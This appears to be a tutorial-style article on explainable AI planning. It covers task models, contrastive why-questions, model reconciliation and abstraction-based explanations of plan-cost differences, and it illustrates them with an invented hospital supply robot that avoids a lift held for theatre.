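# Explaining AI planners in terms their users understand

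## Planners, task models and why explanations miss their listeners

An AI planner is a computer program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Researchers have used planners for tasks such as running an electricity network through the evening peak, steering an underwater vehicle and moving goods with a robot. The people affected by these plans are seldom planning experts, and they want a reason when a plan surprises them. Explainable planning is the branch of AI research that studies how to give them one. A planner can most easily give a reason that refers to its own description of the task, but that reason may mean nothing to a nurse or a dispatcher, who describes the same task in other words and may know different rules.

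### What a planner takes in and returns

A planner works from a task model, a formal description of the task. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) uses a standard form with five parts, $M = \langle F, A, I, G, C \rangle$. $F$ is a set of facts, each true or false at any moment, and $A$ is the set of available actions. $I$ lists the facts true at the start, $G$ lists the facts that must be true at the end, and $C$ gives every action a cost. A situation, or state, is the set of facts that are true in it, and any fact missing from the set counts as false.

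Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can be carried out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Action $a$ is possible in state $s$ only if $pre(a) \subseteq s$, and it leads to the new state $(s \setminus dels(a)) \cup adds(a)$, which is $s$ without the facts the action removes and with the ones it adds. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if every action is possible in the state where it occurs and the goal facts hold at the end. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less.

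Take an invented hospital. A supply robot has to bring a box of dressings from the ground-floor stores to a ward upstairs. It can ride the lift, or go round by a long corridor that ends in a ramp. The robot's task model describes the lift ride like this:

```
action: take-lift
  requires:  robot at stores,  zone_7_state = 0
  adds:      robot at ward
  removes:   robot at stores
  cost:      2
```

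The entry for take-corridor differs in two places: it requires only that the robot be at the stores, and its cost is 9 minutes. Loading and unloading the box take 1 minute each. The item zone_7_state represents the condition of the lift. The engineer who connected the robot to the building's systems numbered the lift 7 and coded its condition as 0 for free, 1 for out of service and 2 for reserved by the operating theatre. This morning the starting facts include "zone_7_state = 2", which the nurses express as "the lift is held for theatre".

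A trip by lift would cost 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. But take-lift requires zone_7_state = 0, which is not among the starting facts, and no action in the model makes it true. So the planner returns load, take-corridor, unload, at a cost of 11. A nurse on the ward sees the robot coming up the ramp and asks why it did not take the lift.

### Three ways to be puzzled by one plan

The help she needs depends on what she is missing. *Human-aware AI* (Sreedharan, 2023) describes three asymmetries between a person and an AI system: knowledge, vocabulary and the capacity to draw conclusions. The lift can illustrate all three.

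A nurse new to the hospital may not know that robots keep out of a held lift. She has seen porters squeeze in beside a theatre trolley and assumes that the robot can do the same, so somebody has to tell her the rule. Researchers devised model reconciliation for this situation. It explains a plan by correcting the parts of the user's understanding that make the plan look wrong.

A nurse with ten years on the ward knows the rule and has heard that theatre has the lift, so without any explanation she would guess why the robot went round. But its display reads "rerouted: zone_7_state = 2", which she takes for a fault in zone 7, and she rings the engineer. This is a vocabulary mismatch, in which the planner's model uses terms that mean nothing, or something else, to the user. Translating the terms is easy if the engineer left a list of what the codes mean. It is much harder if the planner runs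 on a simulator or a learned model with no named facts in it, because a program must first learn from examples which situations the nurse would call "held". A mismatch is easy to overlook when the term is familiar but means something else to the user. Sreedharan points out that two parties can share a word and still tie it to different situations. The nurse may count the lift as held once theatre rings down, while the robot's model may not count it as held until somebody turns a key in the lift panel several minutes later.

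On a slightly different morning, the lift is free when the robot sets out, but the robot is also carrying instruments for the theatre, which is next to the stores, and it always delivers instruments before dressings. Once the instruments arrive, the theatre staff take the lift for their patient. A third nurse knows all of this in her own words but has not put it together, so she is surprised when the robot takes the corridor. Repeating the rules to her wouldn't help. She needs to see that the theatre staff were using the lift because the instruments had been delivered, and that this is why the robot took the corridor.

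A user could soon work through a chain of three steps unaided, but hardly anyone could work through two hundred. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025) start from this gap between what a planner can compute and what a person can follow. They propose using abstraction, a simpler version of the task model that leaves out some details or constraints, and illustrate it with a robotic chef that cannot bake a cake.

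These remedies cannot replace one another. If the new nurse hears that the lift is held for theatre, she understands the words but still doesn't know why that should stop a robot. Sreedharan draws the distinction slightly differently, treating missing knowledge and missing inference as causes of confusion and vocabulary as a barrier to clearing it up. That fits the experienced nurse, who found the answer more puzzling than the plan. Sreedharan's doctoral dissertation, *Foundations of Human-Aware Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making Problems* (2022), therefore has separate techniques for each of the three problems. The practical difficulty is that all three nurses may ask "why didn't it take the lift?", and the wording doesn't show which of them is asking.

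### The planner's model and the user's picture of it

In the literature, $M^R$ is the planner's own task model. The R stands for robot, though the planner may equally be office software. $M^R_h$ is the human's idea of that model, or what the nurse believes the robot's facts, rules, costs and goal to be. It is part of her mental model, which covers her beliefs about the task and about how the planner represents it. No program can read $M^R_h$ directly, so a system that adapts its explanations works from an estimate, written $\widetilde{M}^R_h$, which can be wrong. Notation varies between publications. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) write $M^H$ for the user's model in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, but in the later book $M^H$ stands for a person's model of her own goals and abilities.

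For the new nurse, $M^R_h$ lacks one precondition. In her version of take-lift the robot need only be at the stores, so the trip by lift is valid and costs 4, and the actual plan looks seven minutes too long. In general a plan $\pi$ is puzzling in this way when

$$C(\pi, M^R) = C^*_{M^R} \quad \text{but} \quad C(\pi, M^R_h) > C^*_{M^R_h},$$

where $C^*$ is the cost of the cheapest valid plan in the model named beneath it. The plan is the best available in the planner's model and not in the user's. Her preferred plan need not be one that the robot could carry out. $M^R_h$ records expectations, and a robot that followed hers would end up waiting outside the lift.

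Chakraborti and colleagues' 2017 paper also draws the converse conclusion that a plan that is optimal in the user's model needs no explanation, provided that the user reasons as well as the planner does. The nurse with the instruments does not meet that condition. Her model matches $M^R$ line by line and the corridor is optimal in both, but the plan still surprises her. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, a later survey by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), therefore treats limited inference and a differing mental model as separate problems. The formula also fails for the experienced nurse, but for a different reason: it compares costs across two models as though both were expressed in the same terms. The 2017 paper assumes that the user's model is available to the system and uses the same formal planning language as the robot's.

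How much the two models differ depends on who is listening. The survey distinguishes between end users, the designers who write the task model, and the developers of the planning algorithm. The engineer who created zone_7_state understands it easily, and may want to know why the search took so long, which would not occur to a nurse to ask.

### Why a sequence is harder to explain than a single classification

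Much of the research on explaining AI has dealt with classifiers, programs that attach a label to one input, such as a photograph or a loan application. A common method marks the parts of the input that most influenced the result. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), Baier, Keane and colleagues argued that this method works poorly for programs that choose one action after another. Marking the influential features may show what led to a particular action, but not how the action serves the long-term objective or how the system will deal with what comes next. In the hospital, a display that highlighted zone_7_state when the robot turned left would be accurate but nearly useless, because the turn makes sense only as the start of a route to the ward.

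An action in a plan can serve a purpose that arises only much later. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. It did this to prepare for the evening peak, when the network would have to meet demand without overheating and would have no slack left for reconfiguring the flows. Someone who looked only at the afternoon would find no reason for the reversal.

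Baier and colleagues add that a listener may ask about the sequence of decisions, the algorithm that produced it, or the environment as the system represents it. The objective may also need explaining, since it can be a goal state, a total cost or a condition on the whole course of events. A plan of several hundred steps is hard to present, even without reasons. Carrying out the plan raises further questions. If theatre releases the lift while the robot is halfway along the corridor, somebody may ask why it keeps going or why it turns back.

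Planning has one advantage here, which Fox and colleagues emphasize. The planning researcher Drew McDermott held that a task model should contain "axioms, not advice", meaning that it should describe what is possible and leave the method of search to the planner. An explanation can therefore cite the model without describing the search algorithm. Fox and colleagues conclude that such models are more "intuitive and accessible" for users. That is true for whoever wrote the model but less obviously true for people on the ward, who may not understand "zone_7_state = 2" even though it describes the world and gives no advice about search.

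### From debugging aid to explanation for a listener

Explanation in AI began as a convenience for programmers. MYCIN was an early expert system, a program that applied specialists' rules to advise physicians on infections. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter on the history of the field, MYCIN's developer Edward Shortliffe added a debugging command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. His group then saw that the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician, and built a translator. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) observed that developers increasingly thought explanation important for getting such programs accepted. In the same year, Swartout argued in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that readers of translated code can learn what the program did but not why it was reasonable, because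 the programmer needed that knowledge only while writing the code and never put it in. Planning researchers could use a task model, which records what each action needs and what it brings about. From this they built causal justifications, which show that an action belongs in the plan because its effect supplies a precondition of a later action, and so on up to the goal. In *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users* (2012), Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues generated such arguments from the causal, temporal and hierarchical relations between actions. For the supply robot, the argument would be that it took the corridor because it can unload the box only at the ward, which is correct but doesn't answer the nurse's question about the lift.

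Two papers from 2017 shifted attention to the person asking for an explanation. The American defence research agency DARPA had just launched a large programme on explainable AI, concerned mainly with machine learning, and Fox and colleagues proposed a counterpart for planning, organised around users' questions. They argued that people usually do not want the algorithm's steps retold in plain English. Many planners choose actions using a heuristic, a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and Fox and colleagues call such terms "inappropriate vocabulary" for explaining the process to a human. They argued that a person who asks for an explanation wants knowledge that she lacks and believes the system must have. Chakraborti and colleagues went further by making the difference between the planner's model and the user's the thing to be explained. Earlier planners, they wrote, had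 explained their decisions in terms of their own models, a "soliloquy" that might suit an expert debugger who knew the system's inner workings but was unrealistic for most other people.

### The argument for human symbols

To correct a rule in the nurse's model, a system must be able to state the rule to her. Many current AI systems learn internal representations that have no words attached. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue that whatever representations a system uses internally, it should also be able to communicate in symbols its users already understand. They leave open whether a machine needs symbols to reason well.

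Kambhampati and colleagues argue for communicating in human symbols by ruling out the alternatives. Without shared symbols, either people must learn to read the machine's internal representations, which they call a rather poor way to design our own future, or both sides must rely on raw data that each can perceive, such as images, videos and recorded movements. Raw data works for some purposes, and researchers do explain image classifiers by highlighting regions of the picture. For longer tasks that involve explicit knowledge, however, Kambhampati and colleagues hold that exchanging raw data alone puts an "intolerably high cognitive load" on people. The shared symbols have to be human ones because, although a learning system may form its own abstractions to save computation, there is little reason to expect these to match the ones people use.

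Nearly all of the argument depends on the premise about load, which the paper supports with an observation rather than a measurement. It observes that people coin words even for skills they mostly perform without words. The book by Sreedharan and colleagues gives a good example in basketball's "pick and roll", a phrase for two or three seconds of coordinated movement. It also concedes that a listener probably has to reconstruct the movement in her mind from the phrase, so some of the work remains.

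The hospital example suggests where the premise is strong. A photograph of a theatre trolley in the lift would be as good an explanation as any sentence for the experienced nurse, because she already knows the rule. It would fail for the new nurse, because a photograph can't show that robots must keep out of a held lift, or what would have happened if this one had gone in. Most of what people want to know about a plan is its rules, alternatives and consequences, which raw footage conveys worst. Pointing may well work better than talking for explaining a grip or the angle of an arm, and Kambhampati and colleagues do not ask for symbols exclusively.

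Users can also use a symbolic interface to give the system instructions. A ward manager who can tell a robot to "stay out of the lift during visiting hours" doesn't have to compare recordings of its trips and mark the ones she prefers. But the system then needs a vocabulary of its users' terms, a way to determine from its own data when each term applies, and a way to detect when a term is missing.

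An explanation in familiar words can also give a false reason. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues warn against training a system to produce whatever explanations satisfy users, since people may be content with a misleading account that tells them what they want to hear. They also ask for soundness, a guarantee that the stated reason is the actual reason for the decision, so that the decision changes if the reason no longer holds. "The lift is held for theatre" is sound if the planner, given the same delivery with the lift free, returns the four-minute trip.

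## What people ask about plans and how they explain plans themselves

The nurse's question about the lift and her hospital are both invented. For *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) collected real questions from 15 people outside the field of planning. They showed the participants animations of three plans: a family of five crosses a river in a boat, trucks and aeroplanes deliver six packages, and a robot arranges objects on a grid. Each participant first got a detailed description of the task, then rewatched the animation until they had no new questions.

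Of the 168 questions the participants wrote down, 157 asked why, 6 asked what and 5 asked how. The instructions explain part of this imbalance, since they limited questions about the second and third animations to decisions or actions in the plan. The first animation had no such limit, yet 65 of its 67 questions asked why. The participants already knew the rules, which probably matters more. Krarup and colleagues mention two studies with different results. When Penney and colleagues (2018) had people assess a program playing the computer game StarCraft, over 70% of the questions asked what was going on. In an older study, people learning to use an unfamiliar tool mostly wanted definitions. A nurse in her first week might likewise ask what zone 7 is before asking why anything happened.

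### Why this rather than that

Many philosophers and psychologists hold that a why-question contains a comparison, even if unstated. The asker wants to know why A happened rather than B, the alternative she expected, which is called the foil. Garfinkel (1982) illustrated this with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who, when asked why he robbed banks, replied, "That's where the money is." His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he was a robber. A contrastive explanation addresses the comparison the asker has in mind.

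Krarup and colleagues sorted 151 of the 168 questions, or 90%, into seven contrastive types. The right-hand column shows what each type requires of an alternative plan.

| The user asks why the planner ... | Questions | The alternative plan must ... |
|---|---|---|
| used action A at all | 75 | leave A out |
| used A at that point and not B | 35 | use B there and continue from the result |
| did not use A | 17 | include A |
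| put A before B, or after it | 10 | reverse the order |
| used A outside a certain period | 6 | use A only within the period |
| used A at that time and not somewhat earlier or later | 6 | move A by at least that much |
| did not use A within a certain period | 2 | use A within the period |
| (what, how, or not about the plan) | 17 | – |

The last row includes a question about why a square in the animation changed colour and one participant's "Why am I still expecting the AI to make a human logical decision?"

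The figure of 90% depends on reading a foil into questions that did not state one. One participant made the foil explicit by asking why the son had swapped places with the fisherman and adding that the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. But if somebody only asks why a truck went to the airport, the coding scheme supplies the simplest foil, that the truck does not go there. Only 35 questions named another action that the planner should have taken. For the largest group, a system would have to guess what the user expected. If the nurse asks "why did it come up the ramp?", the system would look for a plan without the ramp, although she is thinking of the lift. This works in her hospital, where the lift is the only other way up, but in a building with three lifts the answer could easily be about the wrong one.

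### Turning the question into a second planning problem

Once a question has a type, a program can turn it into a constraint, add the constraint to the task model and run the same planner again. Planning researchers call this compiling the question into the model. For "why didn't it take the lift?", the program invents a fact that only the lift ride can make true, and adds that fact to the goal:

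```
action: take-lift
  requires:  robot at stores,  zone_7_state = 0
  adds:      robot at ward,  lift_used
  removes:   robot at stores
  cost:      2

goal:        dressings at ward,  lift_used
```

Any plan for the new model also works in the old one, but it must include the lift. To forbid an action, the program does the reverse. It makes a fact such as "corridor not used" true at the start, requires it in the goal, and has the action take-corridor delete it. No action can restore the fact, so a plan that uses the corridor can't reach the goal. If the user wants action B instead of action A at a certain point, the program keeps the plan up to that point, applies B, and has the planner continue from the resulting situation.

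The user then sees both plans and their costs. In the running example of Krarup and colleagues, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, put two pallets on shelves in 20.003 time units. Tom prepares the shelves and then drives to a third shelf where it has nothing to do, which a user might well find odd. If that last move is forbidden, the plan takes 23.502 time units, because Tom is standing where Jerry has to put the second pallet. The comparison shows that the move saves 3.499 time units by getting Tom out of the way.

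A planner can also meet a constraint without doing what the user had in mind, and she learns little from a comparison with a plan she would never have proposed. To answer why Tom did not prepare shelf 4, the planner inserted the preparation near the beginning and then carried on much as before, at a cost of 23.004. Krarup and colleagues devised a stricter version of the constraint, in which at least one goal has to depend on the requested action. The new plan had a cost of 29.003, but in it Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 only to pick it up again.

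Sometimes the answer to "why not B?" is that B is the better plan. Planners that handle durations and quantities often have to settle for a good plan, because finding the best one can take too long or be impossible in principle. Krarup and colleagues tested their method on 840 automatically generated questions about benchmark problems, and one question led the planner to a plan with a cost of about 171, down from about 256. They therefore describe the exchange as a negotiation, in which the user may add further constraints, return to an earlier plan, accept the original or reject them all. The median question added less than four seconds to the planning time, but for 86 of the 840 the planner found no plan within its time limit.

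The method has two limits that matter for the hospital. The user and the planner must share a vocabulary, because a constraint has to refer to actions and facts in the model. If no plan satisfies the constraint, the method reports only that. When the lift is held for theatre, the second problem has no solution, so the new nurse learns that using the lift was impossible but not why.

Users wanted more than a comparison even when a second plan existed. Krarup and colleagues gave the warehouse plan to 20 volunteers. Ten saw the differences between the two plans highlighted, along with the costs, and the other ten saw only the plans side by side. On a questionnaire about satisfaction with the explanations, the first group's median answer was "somewhat agree" and the second group's was "neutral". Volunteers in the first group still asked for "the logic behind the reason" for an action, and one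 wanted the explanation as a sentence.

### Finding the cause of a difference in cost

*Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (2024), by Krarup, Coles and colleagues, presents a later method that finds the missing reason by leaving details out of the task model until the original plan and the user's alternative support equally good solutions. Suppose a user asks why a parcel went by truck 1 rather than truck 2, and the plan with truck 2 takes longer. Saying that truck 2 has to take a longer route only describes the difference. If the plans become equally good once the model ignores the weight limit on a bridge, then the weight limit is a cause. This kind of abstraction only removes constraints, so it can improve the best plan but never make it worse.

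Usually many abstractions would do. Making all driving instantaneous might also equalise the two trucks, but nobody would accept it as a reason. To tell better abstractions from worse ones, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, define two measures. Let $\pi$ be the original plan and $\pi^c$ the plan under the user's constraint $c$, and let $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi^c_\alpha$ be the corresponding plans after abstraction $\alpha$. With $C$ for cost, the degree of convergence is

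$$Conv = 1 - \frac{|C(\pi_\alpha) - C(\pi^c_\alpha)|}{|C(\pi) - C(\pi^c)|}$$

and the degree of perturbation is

$$Pert = \frac{|C(\pi) - C(\pi_\alpha)|}{C(\pi)}.$$

Convergence is the share of the cost difference that the abstraction removes. Perturbation is the fraction by which the abstraction changes the original plan's cost. If no plan satisfies the constraint, Krarup and colleagues use a very large number as the cost difference.

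If the hospital robot may also wait for the lift, which theatre will release in 12 minutes, the corridor plan still costs 11. If the nurse insists on the lift, the best plan is to load, wait, ride and unload, which costs 1 + 12 + 2 + 1 = 16. The explanation has to account for the difference of 5.

| Left out of the model | Best plan | Best plan by lift | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
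| nothing | 11 | 16 | – | – |
| the rule against entering a held lift | 4 | 4 | 1 − 0/5 = 1 | 7/11 ≈ 0.64 |
| 5 minutes of the wait | 11 | 11 | 1 − 0/5 = 1 | 0/11 = 0 |
| 2 minutes of the wait | 11 | 14 | 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 | 0/11 = 0 |
| the minute for loading | 10 | 15 | 1 − 5/5 = 0 | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 |

Loading time is irrelevant, and shortening the wait by 2 minutes explains only part of the difference. Krarup and colleagues consider an abstraction most suitable if it has a convergence of 1 and a perturbation of 0, because they think an explanation should disturb the original task as little as possible. Here that favours shortening the wait by 5 minutes, which would give the nurse a good answer, such as "theatre needs the lift for more than seven minutes, so waiting isn't worth it". But most people would first say that the lift is held, and that reason scores badly on perturbation, because without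 that constraint the robot's plan would never have used the corridor. The measure counts against the obvious reason whenever the user's alternative would have been the better plan without the obstacle.

### What twenty people wrote

Krarup and colleagues then studied whether people explain differences between plans in this way. They recruited 20 English speakers online, including engineers, a data scientist, a carer and a therapist. The participants were not professional users of planners, and each got a complete description of every task in ordinary English, with pictures.

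There were four tasks. In one, a driver takes meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer. In another, a satellite photographs stars and planets with two instruments. The third involves moving wood and iron by cart or train to build two houses, and in the fourth a rover collects samples of rock and soil data and sends them to its lander. For each task, the participants saw the best plan and then explained the effects of two constraints, which made the plan slower or the task impossible. For example, they were asked why the delivery takes longer with a small unrefrigerated truck than with a small refrigerated one. The meat spoils after 21 minutes without refrigeration, so the driver has to visit the butcher first and drive for 35 minutes instead of 25.

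This produced 160 explanations of between 7 and 88 words. Two coders classed 123 as causal, meaning that they contained some reason for the difference, and 37 as descriptive. They classed "Because more steps are involved as two instruments are being used" as descriptive. Another participant wrote that one instrument could take only one type of image, so the satellite had to use and calibrate both, which took extra time. The coders classed this as causal, even though the satellite can calibrate an instrument while it does other things, so the extra calibration time made no difference. The coders initially agreed on 89% of cases.

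For each reason a participant gave, Krarup and colleagues removed the matching rule or duration from a formal model of the task and checked what happened to the plans. They found at least one such abstraction in 151 of the 160 explanations (94%) and concluded that people rely heavily on abstraction. The result may show only that people's reasons can be translated into abstractions, because participants had little to draw on except the task description, and nearly everything in it was a rule or duration the researchers could remove. Even descriptive explanations counted, so someone who wrote that the rover had to make one more journey was credited with abstracting from the duration of journeys. The researchers tested the 94% against a baseline of 50%, but acknowledged that some outcomes might seem likelier than others from the start.

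The 265 abstractions were of 53 kinds, and most concerned preconditions (114) or durations (101). Removing the rule or duration eliminated the whole difference in plan quality in 159 cases, and in 127 of those the original plan's quality also stayed the same. Another 58 abstractions removed only part of the difference. Participants correctly observed, for example, that big houses need more iron, but often overlooked the time needed to load and unload it.

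The figure of 127 out of 159 partly reflects the choice of tasks. The two small trucks differ only in refrigeration, so ignoring refrigeration makes them interchangeable and cannot produce a better plan than the original. In a task like the hospital delivery, people who gave the obvious reason would have scored worse. The measures also don't distinguish causes from descriptions. Sixteen explanations of the truck question mentioned the longer travel time, which received the same top rating as the spoiling meat.

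The remaining 48 abstractions (18%) were irrelevant, meaning that the participant's reason had no effect on the difference. Of these, 27 came from the question of why the satellite takes longer if it uses a particular instrument for one of the images. Participants blamed the time needed to switch the other instrument on and off and calibrate it, which is plausible but wrong. A program that faithfully imitated human explanations would reproduce such mistakes, but this method would reject them because it checks its reasons against the model.

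Krarup and colleagues had also expected people to give a single cause, but the results do not support this hypothesis. Of the 151 explanations with an abstraction, 71 gave one cause and 80 combined two or more. Some differences may need two reasons. For example, the large truck cannot make the delivery because it is too heavy for the bridge and the meat would spoil on the longer route. An explanation with only one of these reasons would leave a reader wondering about the other.

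### Using the findings to generate explanations

*Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by some of the same researchers, builds a program on these results. It starts from the 2024 method, which tried combinations of abstractions without guidance. The new program doesn't repeat a combination in a different order, and it skips any combination that contains a smaller successful one. It chooses what to try next with one of three rough scores: the cost difference that remains, the change in the original plan's cost, or the number of actions by which the original plan has changed.

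They tested it on benchmark problems with between 22 and 66 possible abstractions each. Counting changed actions was the fastest method, taking an average of 218 seconds to find an abstraction that removed the whole cost difference and 327 seconds to find one that also left the original plan's cost unchanged. Unguided search took 323 and 429 seconds. Most of this time goes into solving the planning problems themselves. Several minutes is a long wait for a nurse at a lift, though perhaps not for someone reviewing next week's schedule.

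The companion paper presents people's tendency to use few abstractions per explanation as a finding, but 71 out of 151 is not enough to support that. A better argument for preferring small combinations, as the paper does, is that adding an abstraction can never reduce the perturbation. The test questions were random constraints, and no users have yet judged the explanations. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may resemble a human one without satisfying anybody.

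### What builders of multi-robot planners want to know

People who work with planners every day ask about more than single actions. In *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022) consulted experts on planners that find collision-free routes for many robots at once. They interviewed four leading specialists for about an hour each, whose work covered warehouses, mining, construction and computer games. Ten more experts, mostly from universities, then filled in a questionnaire with example problems and sample explanations.

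Many of their questions would fit the table of contrastive types, such as why a robot waited at a junction or why it did not take a certain path. Others concern patterns over many plans, such as why there is always congestion in a particular area. Some concern the algorithm, and four of the ten questionnaire respondents wanted to know why it takes so long to find a path. One question, "why do I need this many agents?", was about fleet size. The 2021 taxonomy does not cover questions about patterns, the algorithm or fleet size, since its participants watched one plan at a time and did not have to tune a planner or run a warehouse.

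The experts also asked what to change, such as how to alter a warehouse layout to reduce congestion. Brandao and colleagues rewrote each of these questions as a why-question paired with an answer, because researchers usually define explanations as answers to why-questions. This keeps their taxonomy tidy but obscures that the expert was asking for advice, which a reason alone may not provide.

The experts expected different people to need different terms:

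| Who | What they would ask about | In what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers in a warehouse | what the robots are doing now | constraints and settings they can change on the spot |
| Designers of warehouse layouts | efficiency and congestion | corridors, boxes, packing stations |
| Game designers | odd paths, characters that wait or get stuck | connections on the map, costs of terrain |
| Managers | whether the plan is as good as it can be | the figures they care about |
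| Developers | failures, speed, differences between algorithms | search steps, heuristics, parameters, bugs |

These are the experts' beliefs about other people. Brandao and colleagues did not interview warehouse engineers, game designers or lay users, and they name such interviews as a next step.

One of their findings complicates the argument of Fox and colleagues that an explanation can cite the task model and leave out the search algorithm. With thousands of robots and constant replanning, companies use fast planners that do not guarantee the best plan. A robot may then take a detour that nothing in the task explains, because the planner settled a conflict between two robots in an unfortunate order. The experts therefore expected most explanations in practice to refer to the algorithm. A warehouse engineer may not understand such an explanation, but it would be false to tell the engineer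 that there was no better way.

In a large fleet, it also helps to find the event that started the delays. Participants described how a single robot that blocks a path or drives against the flow of traffic can set off a chain of delays, much as one braking car can cause a traffic jam. An explanation that covered only the robot the user asked about would miss this cause, and several respondents criticised the sample explanations for leaving out the other robots. One interviewee doubted that explanations were the most urgent need where people work next to robots, and thought it would be better for the robots to move in ways that need no explanation.

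### Explaining a schedule to the people on it

Scheduling is close to planning, in that a program decides who gets which resource and when. When the bank J.P. Morgan brought staff back to its offices during the Covid-19 pandemic, it had fewer desks than people who wanted them. *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (Pozanco, Mosca and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that explains to employees why they did not get the office days they asked for.

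The company had ranked the kinds of preference, with a minimum number of days in the office first, followed by important meetings, days with colleagues, and favourite weekdays. To explain why an employee did not get a desk on Thursday, the program finds, for each person who did, a satisfied preference that ranks at least as high as her unmet one, choosing the highest-ranking one it can. It then groups colleagues who had the same kind of reason and fills in a sentence template. The employee might read that others got Thursday's desks because their meetings mattered more than her favourite day. Pozanco and colleagues recommend leaving out names where privacy requires it.

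Any employee can understand these terms, because the preferences came from the employees. The explanation is awkward, however, if the other person's preference has the same rank as hers, because it implies that an equally good schedule would have given her the desk and that she was merely unlucky.

In user studies within the bank, employees preferred the program's explanations to ones that people had written. This casts some doubt on the aim of making explanations as human-like as possible. However, desk schedules are much simpler than the tasks in Krarup and colleagues' 2026 study, and employees could prefer an explanation without understanding more from it. Even so, human explanations may be useful as a source of ideas rather than a standard that programs have to meet.

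### What professionals ask of other AI tools

Workplace studies of explanation more often deal with AI in general than with planners. In *User perspectives on AI explainability in aerospace manufacturing* (2025), Morandini, Fraboni and colleagues asked 15 professionals at a large aerospace company about a decision aid for planning and scheduling. The participants sorted 15 cards, each describing a possible feature of such a system, by whether the feature would improve explainability, hinder it or make no difference. They did not judge any actual plans.

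The participants consistently put technical jargon among the hindrances. Their top priority was transparency of the algorithms, followed by a clear interface and a record of the reasons for each decision. They also ranked both feedback on the user's input and error messages with guidance among the helpful features. The researchers had compiled the cards from the literature and discussed them with two of the company's AI experts, so the participants were choosing from other people's ideas. The participants wanted to see how an algorithm works without technical terms, but the cards could not settle the hard part, which is what terms to use instead.

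For *Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center*, Haque, Lapadula and colleagues (2024) visited the command centre in Boston several times and worked with the watchstanders, who take distress calls and coordinate rescues. The centre already uses a program to plan searches at sea, but when the watchstanders voted on where they most wanted AI, they chose data entry. They spent a lot of time copying details from calls into several systems.

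The researchers built mock-ups of a tool that would transcribe a call, suggest questions for the caller and draft the case report. The watchstanders wanted to check the tool's output against the evidence. If the draft said that a 35-foot fishing vessel had no oars, the mock-up highlighted the parts of the call that the statement came from. It also underlined doubtful passages in the transcript, such as "no, ours" where the caller had said "no oars". One watchstander liked being able to "go directly to the source in the transcript". The watchstanders also worried about callers' privacy, about liability if the AI failed in a life-or-death case, and about spending more time correcting its text than it saved them. They suggested hiding the transcript during calls because it might distract or bias them.

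The watchstanders' preferred form of explanation does not carry over directly to a planner. They can compare a sentence in a report with the words somebody spoke. A planner's reason for rejecting the lift concerns a trip that never took place, so there is no recording to consult. A nurse who wants to check the reason has to examine the alternative plan and the rule that excluded it.

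## Correcting a user's picture of the task when the terms are shared

Replanning with the lift as a constraint can show the new nurse that the trip was impossible, but not which rule she is missing. Model reconciliation finds the rule by comparing the planner's task model with an estimate of hers. This works only if both models use the same terms, so suppose for now that the engineer has renamed "zone_7_state = 0" to "lift free" in the robot's model.

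### Two models as sets of features

Chakraborti and colleagues represent each model $M$ as a set of features, $\Gamma(M)$. A feature can be a fact true at the start, a fact in the goal, a precondition of an action, a fact that an action adds or removes, or an action's cost. The difference between two models consists of the features that only one of them has.

To give the nurse more than one mistake, add a second rule to the hospital: the robot may take the corridor only if the ramp at its end is clear. A laundry cart stood on the ramp earlier this morning. The nurse saw it, and hasn't heard that a porter moved it. Her model therefore lacks three features of the planner's:

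- the lift rule: take-lift requires lift free
- the ramp rule: take-corridor requires ramp clear
- the ramp news: the ramp is clear at the start

An explanation $E$ is a set of changes to the user's model. Each change adds a feature that the planner's model has or removes one that it lacks, so everything in the explanation is true of the planner's model. The explanation is complete if the plan $\pi$ is optimal in the corrected model:

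$$\widehat{M} = M^R_h + E, \qquad C(\pi, \widehat{M}) = C^*_{\widehat{M}}$$

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set that achieves this. Its size is $|\Gamma(\widehat{M}) \,\triangle\, \Gamma(M^R_h)|$, the number of features in which the corrected model differs from the old one. With three differences there are eight possible corrected models:

| What the nurse learns | Trip by lift | Trip by corridor | Is the robot's plan the best? |
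|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | 11 | no |
| lift rule | impossible | 11 | yes |
| ramp rule | 4 | impossible | no |
| ramp news | 4 | 11 | no |
| lift rule, ramp rule | impossible | impossible | no |
| lift rule, ramp news | impossible | 11 | yes |
| ramp rule, ramp news | 4 | 11 | no |
| all three | impossible | 11 | yes |

The smallest complete explanation is the lift rule alone, which is also what a sensible colleague would tell the nurse. The table shows the problems with two easier ways to produce an explanation. A program could list every difference, but in a realistic model most of them would be irrelevant to the question. Or it could report only the differences that concern actions in the plan. The nurse would then hear about the ramp rule but nothing about the lift, because take-lift isn't in the plan, and she would conclude that the lift was the robot's only way up.

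### Enough for now or enough for good

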